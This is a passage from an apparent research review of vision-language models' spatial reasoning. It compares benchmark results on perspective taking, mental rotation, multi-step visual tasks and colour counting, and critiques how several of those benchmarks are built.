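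None of these parts measures room size. The scoring also accepts a plan that is rotated or mirrored as a whole. A model could put every room on the wrong side of the hall and lose no points, as long as the doors connected the right rooms. The tie with people therefore shows that Gemini 4 Carbon can work out how rooms connect, but not that it can locate things in them.

### Scores on MindCube, MMSI-Bench and VSI-Bench

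Three other benchmarks show rapid progress. In MindCube, a model sees a few views of a scene and answers questions about relations that no single view shows, sometimes from an imagined position. *Internalizing Multi-View Geometry for Spatial Intelligence* (Fu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tested general models on MindCube-Tiny, a smaller version with 1,050 questions. Tencent's Hy4 scored 90.6%, GPT-6 Astra 84.2% and Claude Opus 5.5 83.9%, the last two at low reasoning effort.

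MMSI-Bench has 1,000 multiple-choice questions, each about several pictures of real scenes, according to *OpenVLHarness* (2026). The questions cover positions, movement and sizes, and some need several steps of reasoning. *S-Agent 2.0* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports scores of 41.9% for GPT-5.4, 53.2% for GPT-5.6 and 71.0% for a model listed only as GPT-6.

The best early score on VSI-Bench, the indoor-video benchmark with more than 5,000 questions, was 45.4%. *SpatialMind* (2026) reports that a specialised model with about 10 billion parameters has now reached 72.3%. ReVSI, a similar video test, gives a better idea of what general models can do. Gong and colleagues list ReVSI scores of 84.2% for GPT-6 and 54.0% for GPT-5.4.

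The percentages for VSI-Bench and ReVSI include partial credit on numerical questions, so they are not simply shares of right answers. Both benchmarks check each numerical estimate against ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%. An estimate that is 12% off meets eight of them and earns 80% of the mark.

A high score on one of these tests doesn't guarantee a high score on another. *Scaling Spatial Intelligence with Multimodal Foundation Models* (Cai, 2026) reports that an 8-billion-parameter model with extra spatial training scored 85.7% on MindCube and 68.8% on VSI-Bench, but only 43.3% on MMSI-Bench. The training seems to have prepared the model much better for some kinds of question than for others.

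Fu and colleagues found a possible reason inside smaller models. They trained a probe to extract the 3-D position of each part of the pictures from the internal activations of Qwen3.5-4B. The probe correctly placed 61% of the points from the first picture but only 11% of those from the other pictures, which it could place only if the model had related the views. Further training that included MindCube questions raised the model's score on MindCube-Tiny from 46% to 77%, but the share of points from the other pictures that the probe placed correctly rose only to 16%. The model learned to answer many more questions without forming a much better joint picture of the scene, at least in a form the probe could detect.

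The trained models' mistakes support the same conclusion. On 274 questions about how the camera had moved between two views, the models got 53% and 57% right, depending on the training method. In every wrong answer, they put the second camera on the mirrored side. These are small models, so the result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra has the same problem.

### Which tasks remain hard

Current models are good at following the camera and worse at noticing that an object has moved. On MMSI-Bench, GPT-6 correctly answered 89.2% of questions about camera movement but 65.8% of those about object movement. "Rotation" tasks can involve either kind of movement. Astra scored 98.5% on MindCube-Tiny's rotation questions, in which the camera turns and the scene stays still. Astra Pro scored 7.2% on *Same Space or Not*, in which an object turns as well.

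Models also find distances harder to judge than arrangements. On ReVSI, GPT-6 scored 95.7% for relative direction and 72.5% for distance in metres, although the two figures use different scoring rules. *Ropedia Xperience 2* (2026) reports a larger gap for GPT-6 Astra at high reasoning effort, with 92.8% for relative position and 27.4% for distance. In *Reconstruction as Spatial Evaluation* (2026), models tried to rebuild a scene from several views, and they recovered the relative layout better than the real measurements in all 54 combinations of model and scene type.

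Neither difference fully explains the results for rotated objects, because noticing a quarter turn doesn't require precise measurement. Another difference is that MindCube names the relevant objects, whereas *Same Space or Not* requires the model to find the change itself. A model may examine dozens of objects in four pictures without ever comparing the changed object across them.

In a further run of the 100-question experiment, Cao and colleagues tested part of this idea by telling Astra Pro which six kinds of edit were possible, without saying which applied. It then found 10 of the 15 mirrored rooms and 8 of the 12 deleted objects, compared with 2 of each in its original answers, but only 3 of the 18 rotations, up from 2. A list of possible edits evidently wasn't enough to help it find most rotations. Marking the object in all four pictures and asking only whether it had turned would show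 whether the remaining difficulty is finding the object or judging which way it faces.

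## Perspective taking and rotation: how things look from somewhere else

The viewpoint tests above mostly gave the model pictures from each relevant position. In perspective taking, the model must work out a view that no picture shows.

Only one of the studies below tested any of the models released in September 2026, and it tried GPT-6 Astra on a single question. The studies show which kinds of questions cause trouble, but the best current models may fail less often.

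### Two levels of perspective taking

Psychologists distinguish two levels of perspective taking. Level 1 is working out what another person can see, and Level 2 is working out how it looks to them. If a numeral lies on a table between two people, Level 1 is enough to tell that both can see it, but recognizing that one person's 6 is the other's 9 requires Level 2.

Prunty, Zhang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* that the same distinction applies to positions. Whether a cup is in front of somebody or behind them is a Level 1 question, because their line of sight is enough to answer it. Whether it is on their left or right is a Level 2 question if they face a different way from the viewer. Adults answer Level 1 questions quickly, but they take longer over Level 2 questions the more the other person's facing direction differs from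 their own.

Strong models can still get Level 1 questions wrong. GPT-6 Astra's mistake about whether the diver could see the fish, described earlier, was a Level 1 error.

### Frames of reference

"Left" has no definite meaning without a frame of reference, a position and a set of directions for describing where things are.

- In a camera-centred frame, left is the left side of the picture.
- In an observer-centred frame, left is the left of a person or robot in the scene, given where they stand and which way they face.
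- In an object-centred frame, the object's own parts define the directions. The left side of a car stays its left side wherever the viewer stands.

Suppose a person is facing the camera, and a cup appears to the left of them in the picture. The cup is on the person's right. If a model is asked where the cup is from the person's viewpoint and answers "left", it has used the camera's viewpoint instead. Researchers call this error egocentric bias.

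A short calculation gives the answer for any direction. Let x be the distance to the viewer's right and y the distance away from the camera. The person is at (0, 4) and the cup at (−0.5, 3), so the step from the person to the cup is d = (−0.5, −1). If the person faces in the direction f, an arrow of length 1, then

distance in front of the person = dₓfₓ + d_y f_y

distance to the person's right = dₓf_y − d_y fₓ

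A negative result means behind or to the left.

| The person faces | The cup is | Side |
|---|---|---|
| The camera | 1 m in front | 0.5 m to the right |
| Away from the camera | 1 m behind | 0.5 m to the left |
| The viewer's left | 0.5 m in front | 1 m to the left |
| The viewer's right | 0.5 m behind | 1 m to the right |

When a person in a picture faces the camera, swapping the viewer's left and right gives the side a cup is on from that person's point of view. This rule is unreliable when the person faces sideways, because their left and right then depend on how far the cup is from the camera rather than on its horizontal position in the picture. To answer correctly, a model needs to judge depth as well as the direction the person is facing.

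### Answering from the camera's position

Early tests showed that AI models have difficulty with other people's viewpoints. In *The 3D-PC* (2024), people were nearly perfect at a basic perspective-taking task, while most of the neural networks scored near chance. *ViewSpatial-Bench* (2025) asked some questions from the camera's perspective and others from that of a person in the scene. It has over 5,700 questions about more than 1,000 scenes, according to *GeoAnchor* (2026), which still uses it.

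Later studies varied the direction the other person faces, which reveals more about how models reach their answers. In March 2026, Prunty and colleagues adapted two tasks from human psychology for four OpenAI models: GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o3 and o4-mini. In the Rotating Figure Task, the model sees a room from above, with a person and a symbol on the floor. One question is whether the symbol is on the person's left or right, so guessing would score 50%.

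| Accuracy by difference between the person's direction and the viewer's (%) | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 78 | 59 | 44 | 19 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 72 | 53 | 43 | 25 |
| o3 | 61 | 56 | 50 | 66 |

When the person faced nearly the opposite way from the camera, GPT-4o got only 19% right, so it usually gave the side that was correct for the camera. The reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, did better when the person and the camera faced similar or opposite directions than at angles in between. Prunty and colleagues suggest that these models swap left and right for a person who faces the viewer but have no method for other angles. The models also had trouble telling which way a figure faced, especially when it faced a corner of the room, even though an arrow marked its line of sight. This may explain some of the lower accuracy at in-between angles.

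In the Director Task, a model looks at a grid of shelves while a "director" stands on the other side and cannot see into some of the compartments. The director might ask for the blue item farthest to their right. The model must reverse left and right and ignore any item the director can't see.

Reversing left and right lowered o3's accuracy only from 85% to 77%, but having to ignore an item hidden from the director lowered it from 97% to 37%. Prunty and colleagues emphasise the models' weakness at Level 2, but knowing which items the director can see is a Level 1 skill. The level that is harder for people may therefore not be the harder one for a model. The same pattern appeared when the grid was made of text characters, so poor vision alone doesn't explain it.

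*Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 103 publicly available VLMs by showing each one a card with characters such as "81" and a toy monkey behind it, then asking what the monkey saw. The models chose the expected answer (here "18") only 9% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing among the four options. In 76% of their answers, they gave the characters as they appeared from the camera's position.

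The expected answers are questionable, however. The card stands upright, so the monkey would see its back, or mirror writing if the card were transparent. The expected answers instead turn the characters upside down, which would be right for a card lying flat between the monkey and the camera. The models clearly tend to answer from the camera's view, but their low accuracy is poor evidence of how well they take another perspective.

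Wang and colleagues also tested two simpler abilities in 24 of the models. The models were right 90% of the time about whether the monkey's view differed from the camera's, but only 26% of the time when they had to rotate the characters. Wang and colleagues conclude that models have both abilities but cannot combine them. A simpler explanation for most of the models is that they could barely rotate the characters.

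### From single objects to whole scenes

*SpinBench* (Zhang, Corcodel and colleagues, ICLR 2026) breaks perspective taking down into simpler skills to find out where models start to fail. Its 2,739 questions fall into seven groups, which range from recognising one object from different angles to predicting how a cluttered scene looks from another side.

Zhang and colleagues tested 43 VLMs, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and open models with up to 38 billion parameters. GPT-5 scored highest among the models at 78.5%, compared with 91.2% for people. For individual tasks, they report Cohen's kappa, which rescales accuracy so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1. A negative value is worse than guessing. The table shows some of the tasks.

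| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise an object from different angles | 0.92 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Tell left from right in one picture | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Tell whether an object moved left or right | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Tell which way a household object turned | 0.12 | 0.06 | 0.93 |
| Choose how a household object looks after a given turn | 0.45 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
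| Choose the picture of a scene from another side | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.86 |
| Predict a relation as seen from the back | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Predict a relation as seen from the left or right | 0.38 | 0.15 | 0.89 |
| The same, with the original relation stated | 0.53 | 0.38 | 0.89 |

Both models match people at recognising objects and following sideways movement. They fall far behind when something turns, even a single household object.

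The last three rows show the difference between a half turn and a quarter turn. From the back of a scene, the nearer object becomes the farther one, so a model only has to reverse the relation. From the side, near and far become left and right. If a meat can is nearer the camera than a pudding box, someone looking from the left side of the scene sees the box on the left. The models still struggled with such questions when the prompt stated which object was nearer, so misreading the picture can't be the only cause.

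Seven models got over 95% right on the view from the back when the prompt stated the relation, and Zhang and colleagues conclude from this that models can learn this kind of reasoning. But while GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 both had a kappa of 1.00 for that view, they had kappas of −0.12 and 0.14 for the view from the side. They had learned to reverse a relation, but not to work out how things look from an arbitrary viewpoint.

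Another task shows a person's face before and after a turn and asks which way the person turned. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right about 97% of the time from the viewer's perspective, but only 17% of the time from the person's own. GPT-5 scored 81% and 78%. People scored about 63% and 80%, so they evidently found the viewer's version confusing, and GPT-5's lead over them on it may mean little.

Zhang and colleagues also checked whether models gave compatible answers to equivalent questions, such as which object is on the left and which is on the right. GPT-5 was consistent in 97% of the pairs, and the lowest-scoring model in 11%. A model that guessed between two options would be consistent about half the time, so a score of 11% suggests a systematic bias, such as naming the same object for both questions.

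### Imagining a turn in a panorama

A model may fail to predict another view simply because the picture doesn't show part of the room. To reduce this problem, *Beyond Localization* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2026) uses panoramas that show the room in every direction. Its benchmark, PCSR-Bench, appeared in May and has 84,373 questions about 2,600 panoramas. In one question, the model must imagine standing at a cabinet, facing a table and turning 90° clockwise, then name the object straight ahead.

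The 14 models tested are mostly open and include InternVL2.5-78B, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Qwen3-VL-32B. The averages are hard to compare directly because the chance level varies between tasks. The last column corrects for this in the same way as Cohen's kappa.

| Task | Average accuracy (%) | Chance (%) | Share of the way from chance to perfect (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare distances | 23.3 | 5.0 | 19 |
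| Count objects | 35.3 | 21.7 | 17 |
| Judge what a limited field of view shows | 57.6 | 50.0 | 15 |
| Imagine standing elsewhere | 21.0 | 18.5 | 3 |
| Give the direction from one object to another | 13.5 | 12.5 | 1 |
| Imagine turning | 7.1 | 6.7 | less than 1 |

Chen and colleagues contrast the 57.6% for a limited field of view with the 7.1% for turning. Most of the gap comes from different chance levels, although the models did somewhat better at counting and judging distance.

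The models were also close to chance at giving directions between objects from the original viewpoint. Their errors after an imagined turn may therefore start with getting the objects' original positions wrong.

Training on questions of this kind raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score for turning from 5% to 43%, so the panoramas do contain useful evidence. However, the training and test pictures came from the same 26 indoor environments, so the model may have learned those rooms. The best current models would probably score higher than the low scores reported here, because GPT-6 Astra did well on MindCube-Tiny's rotation questions.

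### Turning the object instead of the observer

Perspective taking means imagining a fixed scene from a different position, while mental rotation means imagining an object turning as the observer stays still. In a 1971 experiment, Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler found that people needed more time for larger rotations, as if they turned the object in their minds at a steady speed.

Turning an object and walking around it can produce the same picture if the object is alone against a plain background. For example, turning a mug 90° clockwise, as seen from above, has the same effect as walking 90° anticlockwise around it. In a furnished room, moving the observer changes how the whole scene looks, while turning a chair changes only how the chair looks. GPT-6 Astra Pro usually missed turned objects of this kind in *Same Space or Not*.

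The name of a test doesn't always show which ability it measures. *Spatial-IQ* (Rim, Long and colleagues, 2026) calls one of its tasks "mental rotation", but the task tests Level 1 perspective taking, as defined above, because the model has to work out which objects in a stack are visible from one viewpoint and hidden from another.

### Which way, and by how many degrees

In November, Gazak, Swindle and Fletcher (2026, *Sophon*) tested rotation without recognisable objects. Each picture shows a pattern of blue points and a red copy that differs only by a shift, a rotation or a change of size. For rotation, a categorical question is whether the red points should turn clockwise or anticlockwise to match the blue ones, and a quantitative question is by how many degrees.

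Across all questions with a fixed set of answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 82.6%, GPT-5.4 81.4% and Claude Opus 4.6 77.2%. People scored 84–94% on seven of the eight question types and 71% on the other. Opus 4.6 was much weaker on rotation than overall when it first had to describe the picture, getting only 54% of those questions right.

Some models gave the same answer whatever the picture showed. Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered "counterclockwise" to all 200 questions about the direction of rotation, which gives a score of about 50% because both directions are equally common. Grok 4.20 also kept giving the same answer and scored 49.8% overall. GPT-4o answered "45°" to 98% of the questions about the angle.

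A model can seem to estimate a quantity reasonably well by always giving the same answer. If the true angles are spread evenly between 15° and 75°, for example, a model that ignores the picture and always answers 45° will be wrong by only 15° on average. Gazak and colleagues therefore also calculated the correlation between the answers and the true angles, which is 1 if the answers follow the angles perfectly and about 0 if they are unrelated.

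The correlation was 0.69 for people and 0.47 for GPT-5.4 on patterns with polar axes, which measure position by angle and distance from a centre. It was 0.20 for people and 0.37 for GPT-5.4 on ordinary horizontal and vertical axes. No model reached 0.5 on either type of axis. Estimating an angle from two clouds of points is evidently hard for people too, and the human figures are rough because there were only 30 participants.

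Rotation also seems harder for vision encoders to represent. Probes of five encoders recovered the direction of a shift or change of size with 97–100% accuracy, but the direction of a rotation with only 57–78%. After training on 1,000 rotation questions, Qwen2.5-VL-7B still scored at chance on the categorical ones.

### A rotation test for people

Sophon's patterns rotate in two dimensions, but the Revised Purdue Spatial Visualization Test, a standard test of people's spatial skills, requires mentally rotating three-dimensional objects. It shows one object before and after a rotation, and the test-taker chooses which of five drawings shows a second object after the same rotation. In a 2011 study, 1,022 undergraduates scored 63.6% on average.

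In *Agentic AI with Structured CoT for Enhancing AI's Spatial Intelligence*, Monjoree and Yan (2026) gave the test's 30 questions to GPT-5.6 at high reasoning effort in October. They also tried three sets of step-by-step instructions and a version of the drawings with labelled x, y and z axes.

| Right answers | Original drawings | Drawings with axes |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 4 of 30 | 8 of 30 |
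| Step-by-step instructions | 12 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
| Instructions and five worked examples | 12 of 25 | 24 of 25 |
| Instructions that the model helped to improve | 13 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Without instructions, GPT-5.6 got 4 of the 30 questions right. Guessing would get about 6, so this score is no evidence of ability. GPT-4 got 5 right in an earlier study by Monjoree and Yan. The questions and answers are available online, and GPT-5.6 got everything right when it was allowed to look them up. Its low score on the original drawings suggests that it had not memorised the answers.

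GPT-5.6 may have earned its nearly perfect scores with axes without learning to imagine rotations. The instructions include checking whether the axes in each option match the predicted ones, which implies that the axes turn with the objects. If so, a model could ignore the objects' shapes and just compare the axes of the rotated first object with those in the five options. The improvement on the original drawings, from 4 to 12 or 13, is better evidence that the instructions helped, but the model still scored well below the average student.

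Monjoree and Yan also tried GPT-6 Astra Max on one sample question and found its reasoning inaccurate. One question is too few to show whether the newer model has the same weakness.

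## Multi-step visual reasoning: chains of steps and exact answers

Most of the rotation questions above need one imagined turn, but many practical questions need several visual steps, and a single mistake can make the answer wrong. For example, to find which socket a cable leads to, a model must follow the cable through a tangle, and the end of each stretch determines where to look next.

Multi-step visual reasoning is different from long verbal reasoning about a picture. To work out how fast sales grew over three years in a bar chart, a model can read the heights of three bars and do the rest as arithmetic, so it needs the picture only at the start, however long the reasoning is.

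You can't tell from the question alone which kind of reasoning a model uses. A model can turn a picture of a maze into a written grid of walls and openings, then search the grid in text. *RoTA-Bench* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites a study by Rodriguez Salgado, which found that high scores on visual mazes often came from this kind of search rather than from visual planning. A high maze score is therefore weak evidence that a model can trace a path visually.

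### How errors build up

If a model gets each step right with probability p and its errors are independent, its chance of completing a chain of n steps is

chance of a fully right answer = pⁿ

Ten steps at 90% give 0.9¹⁰ = 0.35, so the model would fail almost two chains in three.

| Accuracy per step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% |
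| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% |

Errors are rarely independent in practice. They tend to cluster in difficult pictures, so fully correct answers are more common than the formula predicts. Suppose a model gets every step right in half of the pictures and 80% of the steps right in the other half. It still averages 90% per step, but it gets 55% of the ten-step chains entirely right.

A mistake can also spoil the steps after it. A model that switches to the wrong cable at a crossing may trace the rest of that cable perfectly and still name the wrong socket. It is therefore useful to measure each step's accuracy only on cases where all the earlier steps were right. Multiplying those accuracies gives the chance of getting every step right, even if the errors are not independent.

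Finally, in some tasks the model receives the result of each step and may correct a mistake. The formula doesn't apply to these tasks, because a wrong step doesn't always make the final answer wrong.

### Tracing and tracking

BabyVision, a January 2026 benchmark of elementary visual tasks, includes following a line through a tangle. The best model scored 49.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with 94.1% for adults. That score is a poor guide to how well current models trace lines, because it also covers tasks without a chain of steps, such as spotting small differences, and predates GPT-6 Astra and the other models released since.

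Dividing a picture into tokens may make lines harder to trace. In Qwen3-VL, each image token covers 32 × 32 pixels, so two lines that run 10 pixels apart can share tokens for much of their length. The model must then tell them apart using the numbers inside each shared token. Enlarging the picture would spread the lines over more tokens, but it wouldn't help a model that loses its place between steps.

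### Predicting the result of a change

If a cup stands on a book and the book lies on an envelope, sliding the book away also moves the cup. A robot fetching the envelope should move the cup first. To plan this, it must predict a scene that no picture shows.

*SpaceCast-Bench* (Li, Su and colleagues, October 2026) tested such predictions in 21 models with 3,862 questions about 182 real indoor scenes. The model sees photographs of a scene, reads a description of a change and answers a question about the result. For 13 of the 16 kinds of question, the relevant objects appear in separate photographs, so the model must first combine the views into one layout.

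| Accuracy (%) | Scene unchanged | One object moved, turned or removed | Whole layout turned | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 67.1 | 45.3 | 69.4 | 58.0 |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 63.8 | 43.2 | 66.6 | 55.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 39.9 | 33.7 | 22.8 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-VL-4B after training | 76.7 | 54.0 | 70.8 | 65.7 |
| Guessing | 23.8 | 27.0 | 27.4 | 25.9 |
| People | – | – | – | 87.2 |

Gemini 3.5 Flash scored highest of the 21 models tested, which included none of the models released in September 2026. Six models with extra spatial training scored between 25.7% and 29.1%, about the same as guessing.

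Gemini 3.5 Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus did slightly better when the whole layout turned than when nothing changed, so having to imagine a change doesn't always make a question harder. When a room turns by 90°, every compass direction within it changes by 90°, so a model that has worked out the original direction can apply that turn to get the new one. When one object moves, the model has to work out its new position and compare that with everything around it. The mix of questions may also explain part of the difference, because all the questions about a turned layout concern directions, while those about a single object also cover distances and hidden objects.

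Much of the difficulty lies in working out the layout of the original scene, before imagining any change to it. When Li and colleagues supplied 3-D measurements of that scene as text, the average accuracy of the commercial models in the experiment rose by 30.7 percentage points. The models could evidently work out many of the changes once they knew where everything was. Supplying AI-generated images of the outcome helped much less, partly because many of the images had missing or deformed objects.

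Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-VL-4B on questions that the same program had generated from other scenes. Its score on the benchmark rose from 34.0% to 65.7%, above Gemini 3.5 Flash. It improved least on questions about changes to a single object. Its average on six other benchmarks rose only from 33.5% to 38.1%, so most of what it learned was specific to this kind of question.

*PURESPACE*, by Li, Zhang and colleagues, tests spatial reasoning with abstract solids made of stacked blocks and slabs, without furniture or photographs. Each question shows one solid, and the model must choose which of four pictures shows it after a turn, shows it from above, or shows the piece that would complete it into a cube. The wrong options come from other solids in the easy version, while in the hard version each is a copy of the correct solid with one corner moved.

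No model reached 50% overall. GPT-5 scored highest of the models on the easy questions (38.6%), and GPT-4o scored highest on the hard ones (44.5%). Sixteen people who answered a sample of 60 questions scored 97.1% on the easy ones and 94.2% on the hard ones. The best current models would probably score higher than those tested, which all date from 2025 or earlier and received no special prompting.

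Several models did better on the hard questions than on the easy ones. GPT-4o, for instance, scored only 36.3% on the easy version. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the models lack real spatial understanding, but the way they built the options suggests another explanation. In the hard version, each wrong solid differs from the right one by one change, while two wrong solids usually differ from each other by two. The right option is therefore the one most similar to the rest, and a model could favour it without imagining the solid. The researchers didn't test this.

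They also built a system that splits the task between several programs. A specially trained network reads the solid's shape from the picture, a small language model identifies which view the question needs, and ordinary graphics software draws that view. The VLM only has to find the option that matches the drawing. With this system, GPT-4o scored 97.4% on the easy questions and 87.6% on the hard ones.

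Li and colleagues conclude that the VLM's weakness is in seeing the shape, not in reasoning about it. Their experiment can't separate the two, because the graphics software also rotates the shape for the VLM. A fairer test would give the VLM the exact shape as text and have it work out the rotation itself.

### Acting and checking the result

In RoTA-Bench, a model can see the result of each step before it takes the next. The task is to turn a solid object until its silhouette matches a target, such as the outline of a T-shirt. The model sees the target, the current silhouette and a shaded view that gives some evidence of depth. It chooses one of six directions and an angle of 1°, 5°, 10° or 30°, sees the object after the turn and chooses again. It succeeds when the overlap reaches 0.90, where

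overlap = area that both silhouettes cover / area that at least one of them covers

An attempt fails if the model stops too early, uses up its 48 decisions or goes too long without improving its best overlap.

Ma and colleagues gave 100 of these tasks to nine models. Twenty undergraduates each did 20 of them. The table also includes two simple programs. In the last column, a turn counts as helpful if at least one of the four angles in that direction would bring the object closer to its target orientation.

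| | Success (%) | Average final overlap | Turns in a helpful direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 100 | 0.923 | 83.9 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 17 | 0.598 | 58.8 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 10 | 0.607 | 61.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 10 | 0.578 | 55.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 | 0.484 | 53.3 |
| Random turns | 0 | 0.473 | 53.8 |
| Program that maximises the next overlap | 39 | 0.725 | 63.9 |

Both models scored far below people. With 100 tasks, the difference between GPT-5.6 Sol's 17% and Astra's 10% could be due to chance. The models chose the direction of a turn only slightly better than a random program would, but they were better at choosing the angle. When GPT-5.6 Sol had picked a helpful direction, it chose the best angle 62% of the time, compared with 72% for people and 23% for random turns.

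People needed 16 turns on average, and 83.9% of their turns went in a helpful direction. If every turn had to be helpful, they would have succeeded only 6% of the time (0.839¹⁶). They succeeded every time because they could see when a turn had gone wrong and make up for it. The models had the same opportunity to correct mistakes but rarely recovered.

One reason is that the silhouette can mislead, because the overlap sometimes has to decrease before it can improve. The program in the last row tries all 24 possible turns in a simulator and takes the one with the greatest overlap, yet it fails 61% of the tasks. A second program, which always reduces the true angle to the target, solves all 100.

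GPT-5.6 Sol seems to rely on the overlap more than people do. Ma and colleagues found 211 cases in which a person and the model had the object in exactly the same position. The model improved the overlap while turning the object further from its target in 19.4% of these cases, compared with 10.9% for people. People more often accepted a smaller overlap to get closer to the target, doing so in 33.2% of cases, compared with 23.7% for the model.

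The model also needs to remember what it has tried. When Ma and colleagues repeated 30 tasks without showing GPT-5.6 Sol its earlier views and turns, the share of 30° turns rose from 62.8% to 96.8%, so the model almost stopped making fine adjustments. Its successes fell from five to none, which is weak evidence because the numbers are so small, but the change in the angles is much clearer.

Longer tasks may also be harder for the model. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 12 of the 55 tasks with a known solution of four to six turns, and 5 of the 45 that needed seven or more. Compounding errors could explain this difference, but it could also be due to chance.

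### Counting the blocks of each colour

Some tasks require many correct readings of a picture without any feedback. In October 2026, researchers tested this with computer-rendered objects made of 10 to 15 coloured cubes. Two pictures show each object from opposite sides. One of the 13 tasks is to count the cubes of each colour, from a palette of 12, and it is scored by exact match.

The best model got 7.2% of these answers right and people got 93.3%. The table compares this task with others about the same kind of object. The best model varies from row to row, and the last column gives the score for always giving the most common answer.

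| Accuracy (%) | People | Best model | Same answer every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of blocks of each colour | 93.3 | 7.2 | 1.0 |
| Most common colours | 76.7 | 37.0 | 9.0 |
| Total number of blocks | 76.7 | 40.0 | 34.0 |
| Number of different colours | 83.3 | 70.0 | 24.0 |
| Does the object fit in a given box? | 73.3 | 91.6 | 50.0 |
| Is any column taller than a given height? | 63.3 | 90.0 | 77.0 |

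The models beat people on the two yes-or-no questions, so they can perceive these objects at least to some extent. On the question about columns, though, a model could get 77% right by giving the same answer every time. The models fall furthest behind people when the answer has many parts.

The human scores are rough estimates. Thirty volunteers from the researchers' networks, aged 16 to 35, answered one question per task, so 93.3% means 28 of 30 were right. The 95% confidence interval runs from 79% to 98%, and even its lower end is far above the best model's score.

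The list of models is a more serious limit. Twelve are open models with up to about 35 billion parameters, and the other four are GPT-5, Grok 4.20, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 are missing, so 7.2% may not be the best score a current model can get. Model size made little difference to this task. From the smallest Qwen3.5 model to the 27-billion-parameter version, accuracy rose by 18 to 42 points on six other tasks, but only from 0% to 3% on the colour counts.

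### Why the counts are wrong

Strict scoring isn't the main reason for the low scores. Without extended reasoning, the 12 open models gave the right number for only 32.5% of the colours that were present. Accepting every number that was off by one would have raised the share of fully correct answers to only 20.9%.

The errors also show why the independence formula is unreliable. If each model's errors on different colours had been independent, 0.07% of the complete answers would have been right. The actual share was 0.68%, about ten times as high, because the models tended to get several colours right, or several wrong, for the same object.

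Asking about one colour at a time raised the share of correct counts for colours in the object only from 32.5% to 33.2%. When asked about a colour that wasn't in the object, the models reported blocks of it half the time, up from 22%. When the researchers combined the 12 separate answers, none of the complete counts was right. The length of the required answer was therefore not the main problem.

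The models counted too many blocks far more often than too few. They may have counted a block twice when it was visible in both pictures, but the researchers didn't test this directly.

A 2-D control gives some support to the idea that the 3-D view causes the errors. The researchers drew each object's blocks as separate flat squares in one picture. Qwen3.5-27B's share of fully right answers rose from 3.0% in 3-D to 52.4% in 2-D. Its total averaged 14.9 blocks in 3-D and 11.5 in 2-D, compared with a true average of 11.4. Most of the remaining 2-D mistakes came from calling one gold square yellow. If gold and yellow count as the same colour, the model got 6.0% fully right in 3-D and 89.8% in 2-D.

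Qwen3.5-27B can therefore count coloured squares when each one is separately visible. In the control, no square hides another, there is only one picture, and the squares don't touch. Because all of these change at once, the control doesn't identify what goes wrong in 3-D.

### When a model contradicts its own counts

The researchers then trained Qwen3.5-27B to count the colours, using 800 new objects of the same kind. Its share of fully correct answers rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. They also asked the trained model which colours were most common in each object, which only requires finding the largest number once the counts are right.

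| Source of the answer about the most common colours | Right, all objects (%) | Right, objects it had counted perfectly (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The two pictures | 35.0 | 40.8 |
| The model's own counts, as text | 74.2 | 99.4 |
| The true counts, as text | 99.0 | – |

The model could almost always find the largest number in a list. But when it had only the pictures, its answers often contradicted its own counts, even for objects it had counted perfectly.

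The contradictory answers came from separate requests, so the model couldn't see its earlier counts when it answered from the pictures. Its training had also covered only one kind of question, and it seems to have learned to count when asked for counts, but not when another question requires counting first. A user who needs the most common colour would probably get a better answer by asking for the full counts first and then the comparison.

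Models without this training were inconsistent too. The 12 open models' answers about the most common colours agreed with their own counts for 21.6% of the objects, compared with the 2.4% expected by chance. The four commercial models' answers agreed with their own counts 39.0% of the time.

A disagreement shows that at least one answer is wrong, but not which one. The open models gave the right total number of blocks for 31.8% of the objects when asked directly, while adding up their own colour counts gave the right total for only 3.8%. Always answering with the most common total would have scored 34.0%, more than either method, so neither result is good evidence that the models can count the blocks.

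### More reasoning, missing pictures and probes

Extended reasoning made little difference to the complete colour counts. With a budget of 1,024 reasoning tokens, the 12 open models' average rose from 0.7% to 1.0%. The reasoning version also changed the instructions, telling the models how to break the task into steps.

The researchers let the two largest open models use more reasoning tokens on three other tasks. Accuracy at counting different colours rose from 49.0% without reasoning to 59.2% with 2,048 tokens, then levelled off. Accuracy at counting all the blocks fell from 37.4% to 19.8% with 4,096 tokens. On a task about how an object looks from another side, accuracy fell from 51.5% to 45.8%. Colours are easy to track in writing because the model can add each one to a list, but a list helps less when the model must decide whether a block in one picture is also visible in the other.

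The researchers read 65 samples of reasoning to see where it went wrong. In 42 of the 44 that ended in a wrong answer, the model misread the picture at some point and often built on the mistake. This doesn't prove that the misreading caused the error, because written reasoning doesn't always match how a model reaches its answer. Some of the open models also ran out of tokens before they finished.

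Tests without the pictures showed that some of the other scores are easy to get without looking. On two of the tasks, three models gave the same answer to every question and scored 51% and 43%. In a multiple-choice version of the question about total blocks, the right answer was always the third option, and one model scored 100% without pictures by choosing it every time. The colour counts don't have this weakness, since no fixed answer would score above 1%.

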